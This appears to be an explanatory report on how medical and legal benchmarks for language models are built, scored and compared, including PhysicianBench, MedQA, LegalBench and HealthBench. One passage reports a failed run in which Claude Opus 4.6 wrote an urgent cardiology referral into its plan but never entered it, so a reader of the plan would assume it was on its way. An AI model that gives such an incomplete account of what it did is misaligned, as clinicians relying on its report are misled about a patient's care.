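# Benchmarks for Language Models in Medicine and Law: How They Are Built, How They Compare, and What Carries Over to Social Policy

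## What a professional benchmark consists of, and how medicine and law differ

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, used to compare models. Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs trained on very large collections of text that write text in reply to text. Doctors, patients, lawyers and their clients now use them for work in which a wrong answer can do harm, and hospitals, law firms and regulators would like to know how good that work is. They have many tests to choose from. *InclusionMed* (2026), the first report of an open project that compares medical AI systems, starts from an inventory of 388 candidate benchmarks, all from May 2023 or later.

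A professional benchmark tests a language model on tasks that people would otherwise take to a trained and usually licensed person. Benchmarks for public benefits advice and other social policy work have begun to appear, and their builders face many of the same questions as builders in medicine and law, starting with where to find realistic tasks and what counts as a good answer.

### One medical task from start to finish

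A task, which is one unit of a benchmark, consists of the instruction and materials a model gets and the work it must return. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of the hormone cortisol. The case comes from a Stanford system in which specialists read patients' records and answer questions from primary care doctors, so a real specialist had answered the question before any model did. The builders took the patient's data from de-identified records, shifted the laboratory values slightly, invented a name and address, and had a language model reword the clinical notes.

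In the instruction, the model plays the role of an endocrinologist on 20 June 2022. A patient has written that she feels worse despite taking her hormone tablets, with fatigue, poor appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The model has to work out the cause of her condition from her history, judge whether her dose is adequate, and write a management plan that covers dose changes, tests, referrals and what to do if she gets worse.

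The model has to search for her information in an electronic health record (EHR), the database in which a clinic keeps a patient's history, results, notes and orders, rather than receiving her record as a document. Nine search tools return information such as diagnoses, drugs and blood tests. Four more create drug orders, orders for tests or referrals, appointments and messages, and one saves a file. A language model that works in steps with tools like these is called an agent. The harness is the software that gives the agent its tools, runs it and collects its output for grading. Because a better harness can raise a model's score, Liu and colleagues wrote a plain one and ran every model in it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes Claude, treats any score for an agent as a score for the model and the harness together.

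When the agent finishes, a grader marks both its written plan and its changes to the record. The answer key is closer to a rubric than to the single letter that would answer a multiple-choice question. A rubric is a list of criteria, written for one task, that a grader uses to mark an answer. The answer either meets or does not meet each criterion, and in some benchmarks a criterion carries positive or negative points. PhysicianBench uses "checkpoints" as its criteria, and some of them also allow a "partial" mark. Physicians reviewed the checkpoints to make sure that they still matched the specialist's original advice.

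Code does part of the grading by querying the record after the run and checking, for instance, that an order exists with the right drug, dose and frequency. An LLM judge grades the reasoning in the plan. LLM judges are language models that decide whether an answer meets a criterion or which of two answers is better. The two methods can also be combined, with a language model finding a figure in the text and code comparing it with the correct value. According to Anthropic, code is cheap to run and gives the same result every time but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form, while LLM judges can grade free text but need calibration against human experts.

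Liu and colleagues print one failed attempt at this task, by Claude Opus 4.6. The model found the relevant diagnoses, drugs and results. It then took a raised level of renin, a kidney enzyme, as evidence of primary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands themselves are at fault, and recommended fludrocortisone. The patient has the secondary form, caused by steroid eye medication and opioids. Fludrocortisone is not used for that form and can raise blood pressure. The plan also named an urgent cardiology referral, but the model never entered one in the record, so someone who read only the plan would have assumed that the referral was on its way.

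The last step turns marks into a score. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that a model's answers meet. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks in which the answer meets every criterion. A model that misses one criterion out of ten in every task has a criterion pass rate of 90% but an all-pass rate of zero. PhysicianBench reports an all-pass rate, so the attempt above received no credit for its correct searches.

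Such a number is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the score that professionals get on the same tasks under stated conditions. Liu and colleagues compare twelve models with one another but not with physicians. OpenAI claims that its model outperformed physicians on HealthBench Professional, its set of clinicians' queries, as Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, but the company built both the model and the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

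### The same parts in a legal task

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released a benchmark for legal agents in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) illustrates it with a fictional takeover, the $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. The instruction reads like a note from a partner to a junior lawyer. The agent must search the deal's files for change-of-control provisions, which are contract terms that take effect when a company gets a new owner, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board on the risks. The folder holds eight material contracts and other papers, and the agent must work out which of those other papers, if any, matter.

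The rubric has 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues that the builders planted in the files. One criterion is whether the memo notes that a certain licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. An LLM judge can apply the criteria, and the task counts as complete only if the memo meets all of them. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report which misses two risks out of ten is materially incomplete, since either could change the economics of the deal or surface after closing. This argument is persuasive for missed risks but less so for formatting choices, which the rubrics also cover.

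The two tasks have the same components, but the medical agent enters orders in a database, where code can check for them. The legal agent writes a document, so its score depends almost entirely on the person or model that grades it.

### How a benchmark can mislead

Benchmarks become saturated over time, meaning that top scores get so high that they no longer separate models. *InclusionMed* ran the same eight models on eight shortlisted medical benchmarks and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because they were saturated. It dropped a fourth benchmark, HealthBench, because its scores distinguished too little between the models.

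High scores can also come from contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A model may then repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues note that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and they recommend a held-out set of tasks, which the builders keep private so that no model can have trained on them. Keeping tasks private does not always prevent contamination, because the tasks may be based on published material. The private diagnostic test in *InclusionMed* consists of cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the originals may well be in models' training data.

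A harder problem is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A high mark on a licensing exam shows that a model can choose the right option about a patient whom somebody else has described, but not that it could have found the facts in the patient's record. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Their sample stops in 2024 and leaves out work that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the newer professional benchmarks, many of which were designed to fix this problem.

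### How medicine and law differ as fields to test

Medical benchmarks can draw on clinical guidelines, which set out accepted care for a given condition. The physicians who reviewed PhysicianBench checked each reference solution against guidelines and looked for required follow-up that it left out. Benchmarks can often also test answers against a fact about the patient. *InclusionMed* withholds the final diagnosis in 312 hospital cases and has the model name it. A patient's later health is a less reliable guide to the quality of advice, because patients can recover after poor treatment or die after good treatment. The answer key for the adrenal task is a specialist's opinion, not the patient's later health.

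In law, the result of a case is an even worse guide. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief may lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, while a weak one may win because the law clearly favours its side. Graders who could pick out the winning brief might only be identifying the stronger case. Outcomes can serve as an answer key for forecasting court decisions, a narrower skill than writing a good brief, and *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, includes a large dataset for that purpose.

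Medicine and law also differ in the source material available for benchmarks. Major vendors of health record systems support a common standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), so a test record can work much like one in a clinic. US privacy rules under the health law HIPAA also list the identifiers a hospital must remove before a record counts as de-identified. In law, court judgments are public, and several older benchmarks use them, but advice and deal files are confidential. Harvey's builders began with real client matters and broke them into typical tasks, but the Crestview deal is invented. Inventing the deal protects clients, but the files may therefore include few problems that their writers would not have anticipated.

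Law also depends on binding authority, the statutes and rulings that a court must follow, which differ between jurisdictions. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that legal search has to return sources that are right for both the jurisdiction and the date. An otherwise careful answer is wrong if it rests on another state's statute or an outdated one. As a result, the number of country-specific legal benchmarks has grown. *LexRubric* (2026), which has 649 open-ended items on Chinese law and 12,337 expert-written criteria, cautions that it does not fully represent other legal systems. Some medical tasks also depend on local rules. CHI-Bench, a set of US healthcare administration tasks, covers insurers' approval of treatment in advance, where the right answer depends on local procedure much as it does in law or in a benefits office.

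Law is also adversarial, so opposite answers to the same file can both be good, depending on the client. One task in BigLaw Bench, an earlier and mostly private Harvey benchmark, is to revise an indemnification clause, which settles who bears certain losses, in the client's favour. The other side's lawyer would need to do the reverse. A rubric for such work has to specify which side the model represents, and even then experienced lawyers may disagree about tactics. Such tasks may therefore not meet Anthropic's proposed test for a good task, which is that two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict.

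The reasoning behind an answer matters too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model helps a judge, a correct result is not enough, because the public must be able to accept the reasoning and legal authorities behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that only law requires a model's reasoning to be audited. This overstates the difference, since PhysicianBench has checkpoints for clinical reasoning. But a doctor's sound conclusion can help a patient even when the stated reasons are poor, whereas a legal opinion consists largely of its reasons.

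### From exam questions to agents

Early benchmarks in medicine and law had fixed answers. MedQA took its questions from medical licensing exams, and LegalBench scored legal reasoning against labels or reference answers. Such tests are easy to mark but leave out most of what professionals write, so builders turned to open answers marked against rubrics, in HealthBench for medicine and BigLaw Bench for law. Later benchmarks tested agents. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) had them search patient records to answer 2,931 clinical questions, and by 2026 PhysicianBench and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark required them to produce finished work. The older forms are still in use.

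| Benchmark | Field | Year | Type of task | Who or what grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 2021 | Multiple-choice exam questions | Code, against an answer key |
| LegalBench | Law (mainly US) | 2023 | Short legal reasoning tasks | Mostly code, against labels or reference answers |
| LawBench | Law (China) | 2023 | Recall and application of law | Code, against labels or reference answers |
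| BigLaw Bench | Law (US firms) | 2024 | Written work for litigation and deals | Lawyers and LLM judges, in the 30 tasks that Yang and colleagues released |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 2025 | Replies in health conversations | LLM judge, with physicians' rubrics |
| FHIR-AgentBench | Medicine | 2025 | Questions that need a search of patient records | Automatic checks of the records found and the answer |
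| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 2026 | Replies to clinicians' queries | LLM judge, with physicians' rubrics |
| PhysicianBench | Medicine | 2026 | Orders and notes in a patient record | Code and LLM judge |
| TW-LegalBench | Law (Taiwan) | 2026 | Bar-exam essays and verdict prediction | LLM judge for the essays, calibrated to official rubrics |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Law (large firms) | 2026 | Documents drafted from a client's files | LLM judge, with experts' rubrics |

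## Questions with a fixed answer: licensing exams and legal reasoning tests

Fixed-answer questions are the oldest form of benchmark in both fields, and a computer can mark them by comparing letters or words. People building medical benchmarks could draw on licensing exams. Lawyers sit licensing exams too, and one of the best-known claims about a language model came from the US bar exam. But most questions in legal benchmarks come from scholars' datasets or from lawyers who wrote them for the purpose.

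### MedQA and the MultiMedQA collection

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock licensing exams from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, all publicly available online. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. To comply with fair-use law, they shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each English question, leaving four. A random guess is therefore right 25% of the time, compared with 20% for five options.

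One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture is negative. The model has to pick the most likely cause from chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia. The question also mentions the man's diabetes and his mother's arthritis, which are irrelevant to the answer. Other MedQA questions are shorter and ask for a single fact, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia.

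*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Google, introduced a collection of question sets called MultiMedQA. It combines MedQA with three other multiple-choice sets: MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; PubMedQA, on medical research; and the clinical topics of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also includes three sets of open-ended questions from the public. One of these, HealthSearchQA, was new and has 3,173 health questions that people often type into search engines. Code can mark the multiple-choice sets, but Singhal and colleagues needed clinicians to judge answers to the public's questions.

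### LegalBench

Law had fixed-answer tests before LegalBench. Yang and colleagues list SARA (2020), which tests applying statutes; CaseHOLD (2021), which is multiple-choice; and LexGLUE (2022), a group of language tasks with fixed labels. Most tests of that period suited models that learned one task from many labelled examples. Large language models can attempt a new task from an instruction and a few examples, so a benchmark for them can include many small question sets.

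Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published a prototype of *LegalBench* with 44 such sets and asked lawyers and computer scientists to contribute more. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) describe the full version, which has 162 sets from 36 sources. They call each set a "task", although a model answers one short question at a time. Some sets rework existing data. For example, the team turned CUAD, a collection of long contracts annotated by lawyers, into yes-or-no questions about single clauses. Other sets use data that legal scholars had labelled for their own research and never released, and the contributors wrote the rest for LegalBench. Sets have 563 questions on average, and each has at least 50.

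Guha and colleagues sorted the sets using IRAC, a scheme that American law schools teach: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. They added two skills that do not fit the scheme well, interpreting legal texts and understanding how legal arguments work.

| Type of reasoning | Example, shortened | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Someone on social services support writes that the office wants a year of bank information. Does the post concern public benefits? | Yes |
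| Rule-recall | What must a group show before a US federal court lets it sue as a class? | Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy |
| Rule-conclusion | Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. Does the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law govern the contract? | Uniform Commercial Code |
| Rule-application | The same question, with an explanation | An explanation without errors that points out that a bike is a "good" |
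| Interpretation | A clause lets one party enter the other's information system and download its files. Does it give a right to audit? | Yes |
| Rhetorical understanding | A judge's sentence sets out what "to animadvert" means. Does it define a term? | Yes |

Code marks most of these by exact match with the label. Where one label is much more common than the other, Guha and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on each label. If nine clauses in ten contain no audit right, a model that always answers "no" has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. A person with legal training used a written guide to mark the rule-application explanations and one set of rule-recall questions.

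Nearly three quarters of the sets test interpretation, many of them on contracts and merger agreements, so an average over all sets would mostly measure how well a model reads short commercial texts. The builders left out questions on which reasonable lawyers might disagree. They also left out long documents, because most models at the time could take in only a few pages. Each set tests one step of the IRAC scheme, but a lawyer has to apply all four steps to the same facts.

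### Scores at launch and in 2026

The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. Singhal and colleagues reached 67.6% on a four-option version of the questions with Flan-PaLM, a Google model, more than 17 points above the previous best. They had the model answer each question eleven times and took the most common answer, which added more than seven points. With the fifth option put back, Flan-PaLM scored 62.0%.

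Vals AI, a company that tests models and publishes the results, has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. The last table in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), dated 16 April 2026, lists OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52% and twelve more models above 95%. On the 2,000 MedQA questions used, chance alone can move a score near 96% by almost a point either way, so the order of the leading models means little.

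Vals AI also added racial stereotypes to the questions without changing the correct answers. Even o1 did significantly worse on the altered versions, for every racial group in the test.

LegalBench had no overall score at launch. In 2023 GPT-4 led in every category on the main table, but its scores ranged from 59.2% for recalling rules to 89.9% for reaching conclusions. Its explanations were free of errors 82.2% of the time. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (13 October 2026) combines the results into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). On the same table, GPT-3.5 scores 64.37% and GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 model, scores 80.46%.

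Top scores on LegalBench are still further from the maximum than those on MedQA, but LegalBench separates strong models poorly. The top ten models score within 1.6 points of each other, and Claude Opus 4.8, a recent and expensive model, scores slightly below a small Gemini model from April 2025. Some of the remaining errors may also reflect the answer key. For example, one question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The answer key gives Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Vals AI marked as wrong an answer that named Rule 5 as the main source and also mentioned Rule 4, but it calls the question tricky because both rules deal with notice.

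### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Most US states require new lawyers to pass a bar exam. Many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which has a multiple-choice part, essays and practical writing tasks. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported in late 2022 that GPT-3.5 failed the multiple-choice part, although it did much better than chance. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 was at about the 10th. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, reported almost the same score for GPT-4, 297. Both scores are above Arizona's pass mark, which is notably high at 273, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

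Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, disputed the percentile. GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile only when compared with people who took the Illinois exam in February. Many of them had failed in July and were retaking it, and they score well below test-takers in general. GPT-4's score falls to the 69th percentile against a July group (Tech Brew, 2024). It falls to the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays against first-time test-takers, according to the abstract quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024).

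The original researchers rejected this conclusion, VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported. The right comparison group depends on what the percentile is for. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that Martínez told a meeting of New York lawyers that first-time takers are the fairest comparison, or people who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Comparing GPT-4 with February takers is hard to justify for either purpose.

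GPT-4 still passed comfortably. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that Martínez also confirmed its score of 75.66% on the multiple-choice part. GPT-4 did worse on the essays than on the exam as a whole, which the headline percentile concealed. Much newer models have since overtaken it, so the dispute now matters mainly for how people interpret a human baseline.

### Replacing the correct option

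A model could do well on an exam by working out what is wrong with a patient, or by recognising an option that often appears alongside certain words. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They took 100 MedQA questions, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions of each question, with an instruction to reason step by step. The facts about the patient had not changed, so Bedi and colleagues expected a model that reasons from those facts to do equally well on both versions.

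All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers. The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Bedi and colleagues suggest that models rely on familiar answer patterns. That could plausibly explain a fall as large as Llama's, but the edited question is also harder. In the original, a test-taker can pick the most likely of four diagnoses, but choosing "none" requires ruling out the other three. No doctors took the edited test, so the study cannot show how much a competent person's score would also fall.

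Newer models do better, but the effect remains. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, repeated the experiment with four models on 100 MedQA questions. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tried it on 2,382 questions from four medical datasets, with models that had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 model configurations they tested.

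| Model | Test run by | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Bedi and colleagues | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Afrasyab | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | Afrasyab | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | Afrasyab | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Afrasyab | 96% | 94% |
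| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | Du and colleagues | 82.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, without reasoning | Du and colleagues | 78.6% | 68.4% |

The three experiments are not strictly comparable. Afrasyab told the models that the right answer might be missing from the list, which probably helped them. But the clinician in the 2025 study accepted only 68 of 100 edited questions, so in experiments without such a check, some choices scored as wrong may be defensible. When Afrasyab moved to 200 questions from MedMCQA, the same four models chose a wrong option between 25% and 41% of the time.

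A model might also fail because it never knew the answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) avoids this problem by including only questions that a model had reliably answered correctly. The instructions included a warning that there might be no valid option, and a wrong choice lost a point. Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked a wrong option on 9.1% of these questions, and GPT-5-mini did so on 12.8%.

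There is less evidence from law. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev, a model built for quick decisions, and similar models on lists of options from European Court of Human Rights cases. When every correct option was removed and "none of the above" was added, the models chose "none of the above" in only 7% to 37% of the lists. They chose it in at least 93% when random options replaced the original wrong ones. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from wrong but plausible options, and a lawyer looking for the relevant provision encounters many of these.

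### Asking without options

Multiple-choice exams give a model a short list of answers that includes the right one, which doctors don't get when they diagnose a patient. *From Small to Large* (2026) removed the options from 2,576 medical exam questions, including those from MedQA, and mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with a significant drop for each model. The gap between small and large models was also wider without the options. *ROUNDS* (2026) found the same pattern with seven models on five datasets, but the size of the drop varied a lot. One small model, Qwen3-4B, lost 16.6 points on MedQA and 54 points on a set of skin conditions.

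Guessing explains only part of these falls. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one, and some exam questions make little sense without their options. Still, a score near 80% on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that the model would have thought of the diagnosis without the options.

The MultiMedQA results also show a gap between exam scores and the quality of written answers. Flan-PaLM had the best scores of its time on all the multiple-choice sets, but clinicians found that only 61.9% of its written answers to the public's questions agreed with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. They rated 29.7% of its answers as potentially harmful, against 5.7% of the clinicians' answers. Singhal and colleagues then tuned the model on a few examples of good answers to produce Med-PaLM, which came close to the clinicians on both measures.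 The sample was only 140 questions, and a single clinician rated each answer. Even so, this small adjustment made a large difference to the written answers that an exam score would not have predicted.

Models that score higher on medical exams also tend to do better in clinical evaluations. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on medical question sets. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Scores on different question sets correlated much more closely with one another than with clinical performance. A hospital could reasonably use such scores to rule out weak models, but not to choose between two strong ones.

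### What the format still offers

Questions with fixed answers are cheap to run. Claude Fable 5 used about 1,500 tokens, or pieces of words, per LegalBench question, which costs at most eight cents at its listed price. Yang and colleagues valued the attorney time behind their study of 30 written legal tasks at about $48,500. The low cost lets builders ask thousands of questions and detect small differences that a few dozen tasks would miss. It also makes the format attractive in fields with less money than medicine or corporate law, and multiple-choice questions now exist on SNAP, the US food assistance programme.

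The marking is also exactly repeatable and needs no expert or LLM judge. A model's answers can vary slightly between runs. When Afrasyab ran 50 of the edited MedQA questions five times, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points.

Badly formatted answers can distort the scores. In the 2023 LegalBench results, the small model Vicuna-7B scored 3.9% on issue-spotting, although nearly all of those questions are yes-or-no and random guessing would have scored about 50%. Guha and colleagues say the Vicuna models scored low because they often returned blanks or random characters. An unusually low score is therefore a reason to read some of the answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

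Changing a test's format may partly fix saturation. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the answers to several questions into one long list, which gives a model more plausible options to choose from. On RACE, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% and the smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 91.8% in the usual format. With pooled answers they scored 92.9% and 76.8%, so the gap between them grew from 4.5 points to 16.1. Removing some of the correct answers from the list made the test harder still. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with images, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer for 54% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed.

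## Written answers marked against expert rubrics

People who ask a chatbot a medical or legal question usually want a written answer, and two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. Benchmarks of such answers therefore rely on rubrics. Harvey's BigLaw Bench used them for legal work in 2024. OpenAI's HealthBench used them for medicine in 2025, on a much larger scale, and calculates scores in almost the same way.

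### HealthBench

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI created them with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and they cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The user is a member of the public in some conversations and a health professional in others. The model writes the next reply, and an LLM judge marks only that reply.

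Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test software, lists the number of conversations in each theme.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the care and resources available where the user lives |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Deals with ambiguous symptoms or unsettled medical knowledge |
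| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Matches the user's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices that information is missing and asks for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises an emergency and directs the user to the right care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Writes or structures clinical documents |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the user needs |

The doctors wrote 48,562 unique criteria, a figure that National Law Review's *HealthBench* also reports. Each criterion falls under one of five types of behaviour, which OpenAI calls axes: completeness (39% of the criteria), accuracy (33%), awareness of context (16%), quality of communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). An accurate reply can therefore still score badly if it leaves a lot out.

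Inspect Evals illustrates a rubric with the case of a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, 5 for explaining why people need insulin and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points if it makes up clinical information and 2 if the explanation is too technical. Chen and colleagues call yes-or-no criteria like these "atomic".

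Points range from −10 to +10 per criterion, and the score for one task is:

**task score = points from all criteria that the answer meets ÷ sum of all positive points in the rubric**

An answer "meets" a negative criterion when it makes the mistake the criterion describes. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, worth +10, +7, +5 and −8, and an answer meets the first, third and fourth. It earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 22, or 32%. Without the mistake, it would have scored 15/22, or 68%.

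A mistake lowers the score less when the rubric has more positive points. The 8-point error takes 36 percentage points off the score in this example, but it would take off only 13 if the rubric had 60 positive points. Enough useful statements can also offset a dangerous one, which all-pass scoring would not allow.

A model's overall score is the average over all tasks. An answer with serious mistakes and little to offset them can score below zero on a task, but the software clips the final average to between 0 and 1, which can hide how badly a weak model does. In a chart OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-4o scores exactly 0.0 on the hardest part of HealthBench, and its true average was probably negative.

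The part that is hardest for models, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at HealthBench's launch, scored 32% on it. Another subset, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and checks only for 34 behaviours that doctors strongly agreed were important. Strong models meet about 95% of these criteria, so most of the points they lose on the full benchmark must come from criteria without that level of agreement.

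Consensus is more useful for finding specific dangers than for ranking good models. In a second chart from the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI reported error rates on the urgent cases of 20.6% for GPT-4o, 3.4% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On cases where the reply had to suit local health care, the rates were 13.7%, 6.2% and 0%.

HealthBench gives models credit for asking for missing information, but the test ends with the model's reply. It can show that a model asked a woman with abdominal pain whether she might be pregnant, but not how the model would have used her answer.

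### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for clinicians' own use of chatbots. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for health care providers, reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed to it. The benchmark includes conversations that many of them had with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's chatbot for medical professionals, during their ordinary clinical, academic and research work. About a third of the tasks come instead from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately tried to make the model fail.

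The physician who held each conversation also wrote its rubric and scored the model's reply from 1 to 7 as a measure of how difficult the case was for the model. A second physician checked the task's realism and the rubric's quality, and a final review settled anything still unclear. OpenAI kept 525 of the 15,079 candidate tasks, and difficult cases are about 3.5 times as common in the final set as they were among the candidates.

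The tasks cover three uses. Nearly half (256) are consultations about diagnosis, treatment or other decisions on a patient's care. Another 142 involve writing, such as notes, summaries and messages to patients, and 78 involve finding and combining medical research. OpenMFM's breakdown does not assign the remaining 49 tasks to a use.

Because hard cases are so common, a score of 50% does not mean that a model handles only half of clinicians' questions well. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which then ran on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0 overall but 69.0 on typical cases from ordinary use. OpenMFM notes that physicians judged difficulty by the answers of OpenAI's models. Favoring cases that those models handled poorly should, if anything, lower OpenAI's scores relative to its competitors'.

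The launch results also show how much the product around a model can affect its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 with the clinicians' product and 48.1 without it, while physicians' own answers scored 43.7. On consultations, both versions scored about 51. On writing tasks, the product raised the score from 34.6 to 64.1, so the overall gap is of little use to a hospital that wants help with diagnosis.

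The Decoder cautions that it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the clinical product and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. The large gain in writing could mean that the product writes better documents, that it has instructions to include the items physicians' rubrics typically list, or both. Such instructions would also help a clinic whose own doctors want the same items.

HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 to grade answers and, in its main comparisons, averages the scores of eight answers per task. Averaging reduces the effect of chance variation between answers, but not the effect of having only 525 tasks. The tasks also leave out work inside an electronic health record and the rules of a particular hospital.

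### Why longer answers need an adjustment

Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a model can raise its score by writing more. Some of the added material will be useful, but a clinician between appointments may be worse off with a reply twice as long, even if it meets one more criterion.

OpenAI began to adjust scores for length in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in April. A reply of 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, keeps its score. Every additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and by 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

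GPT-5.1 shows how much the adjustment can change. Its replies on HealthBench averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 above the threshold:

**64.2 − (2,222 ÷ 500) × 2.99 = 50.9**

GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the five OpenAI models in the report, 64.2, and the lowest adjusted score, 50.9. GPT-5, an older model whose replies averaged 2,904 characters, scored 63.1 raw and 57.7 adjusted. From the raw scores alone, GPT-5.1 would seem to be a slight improvement over GPT-5.

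OpenAI estimated the rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes. On HealthBench Professional, going from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points, and the adjustment subtracts 3.8 of those points. OpenMFM reports that GPT-5.4 gained between 5.6 and 7.3 points when it reasoned more before answering, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting in the comparison, and that longer replies do not explain the gain.

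Among versions of the test, the rate is highest on HealthBench Hard, at 3.92 points per 500 characters, and lowest on Consensus, at 0.20. The low rate on Consensus makes sense, since a model that already meets 95% of the criteria has little to gain from writing more.

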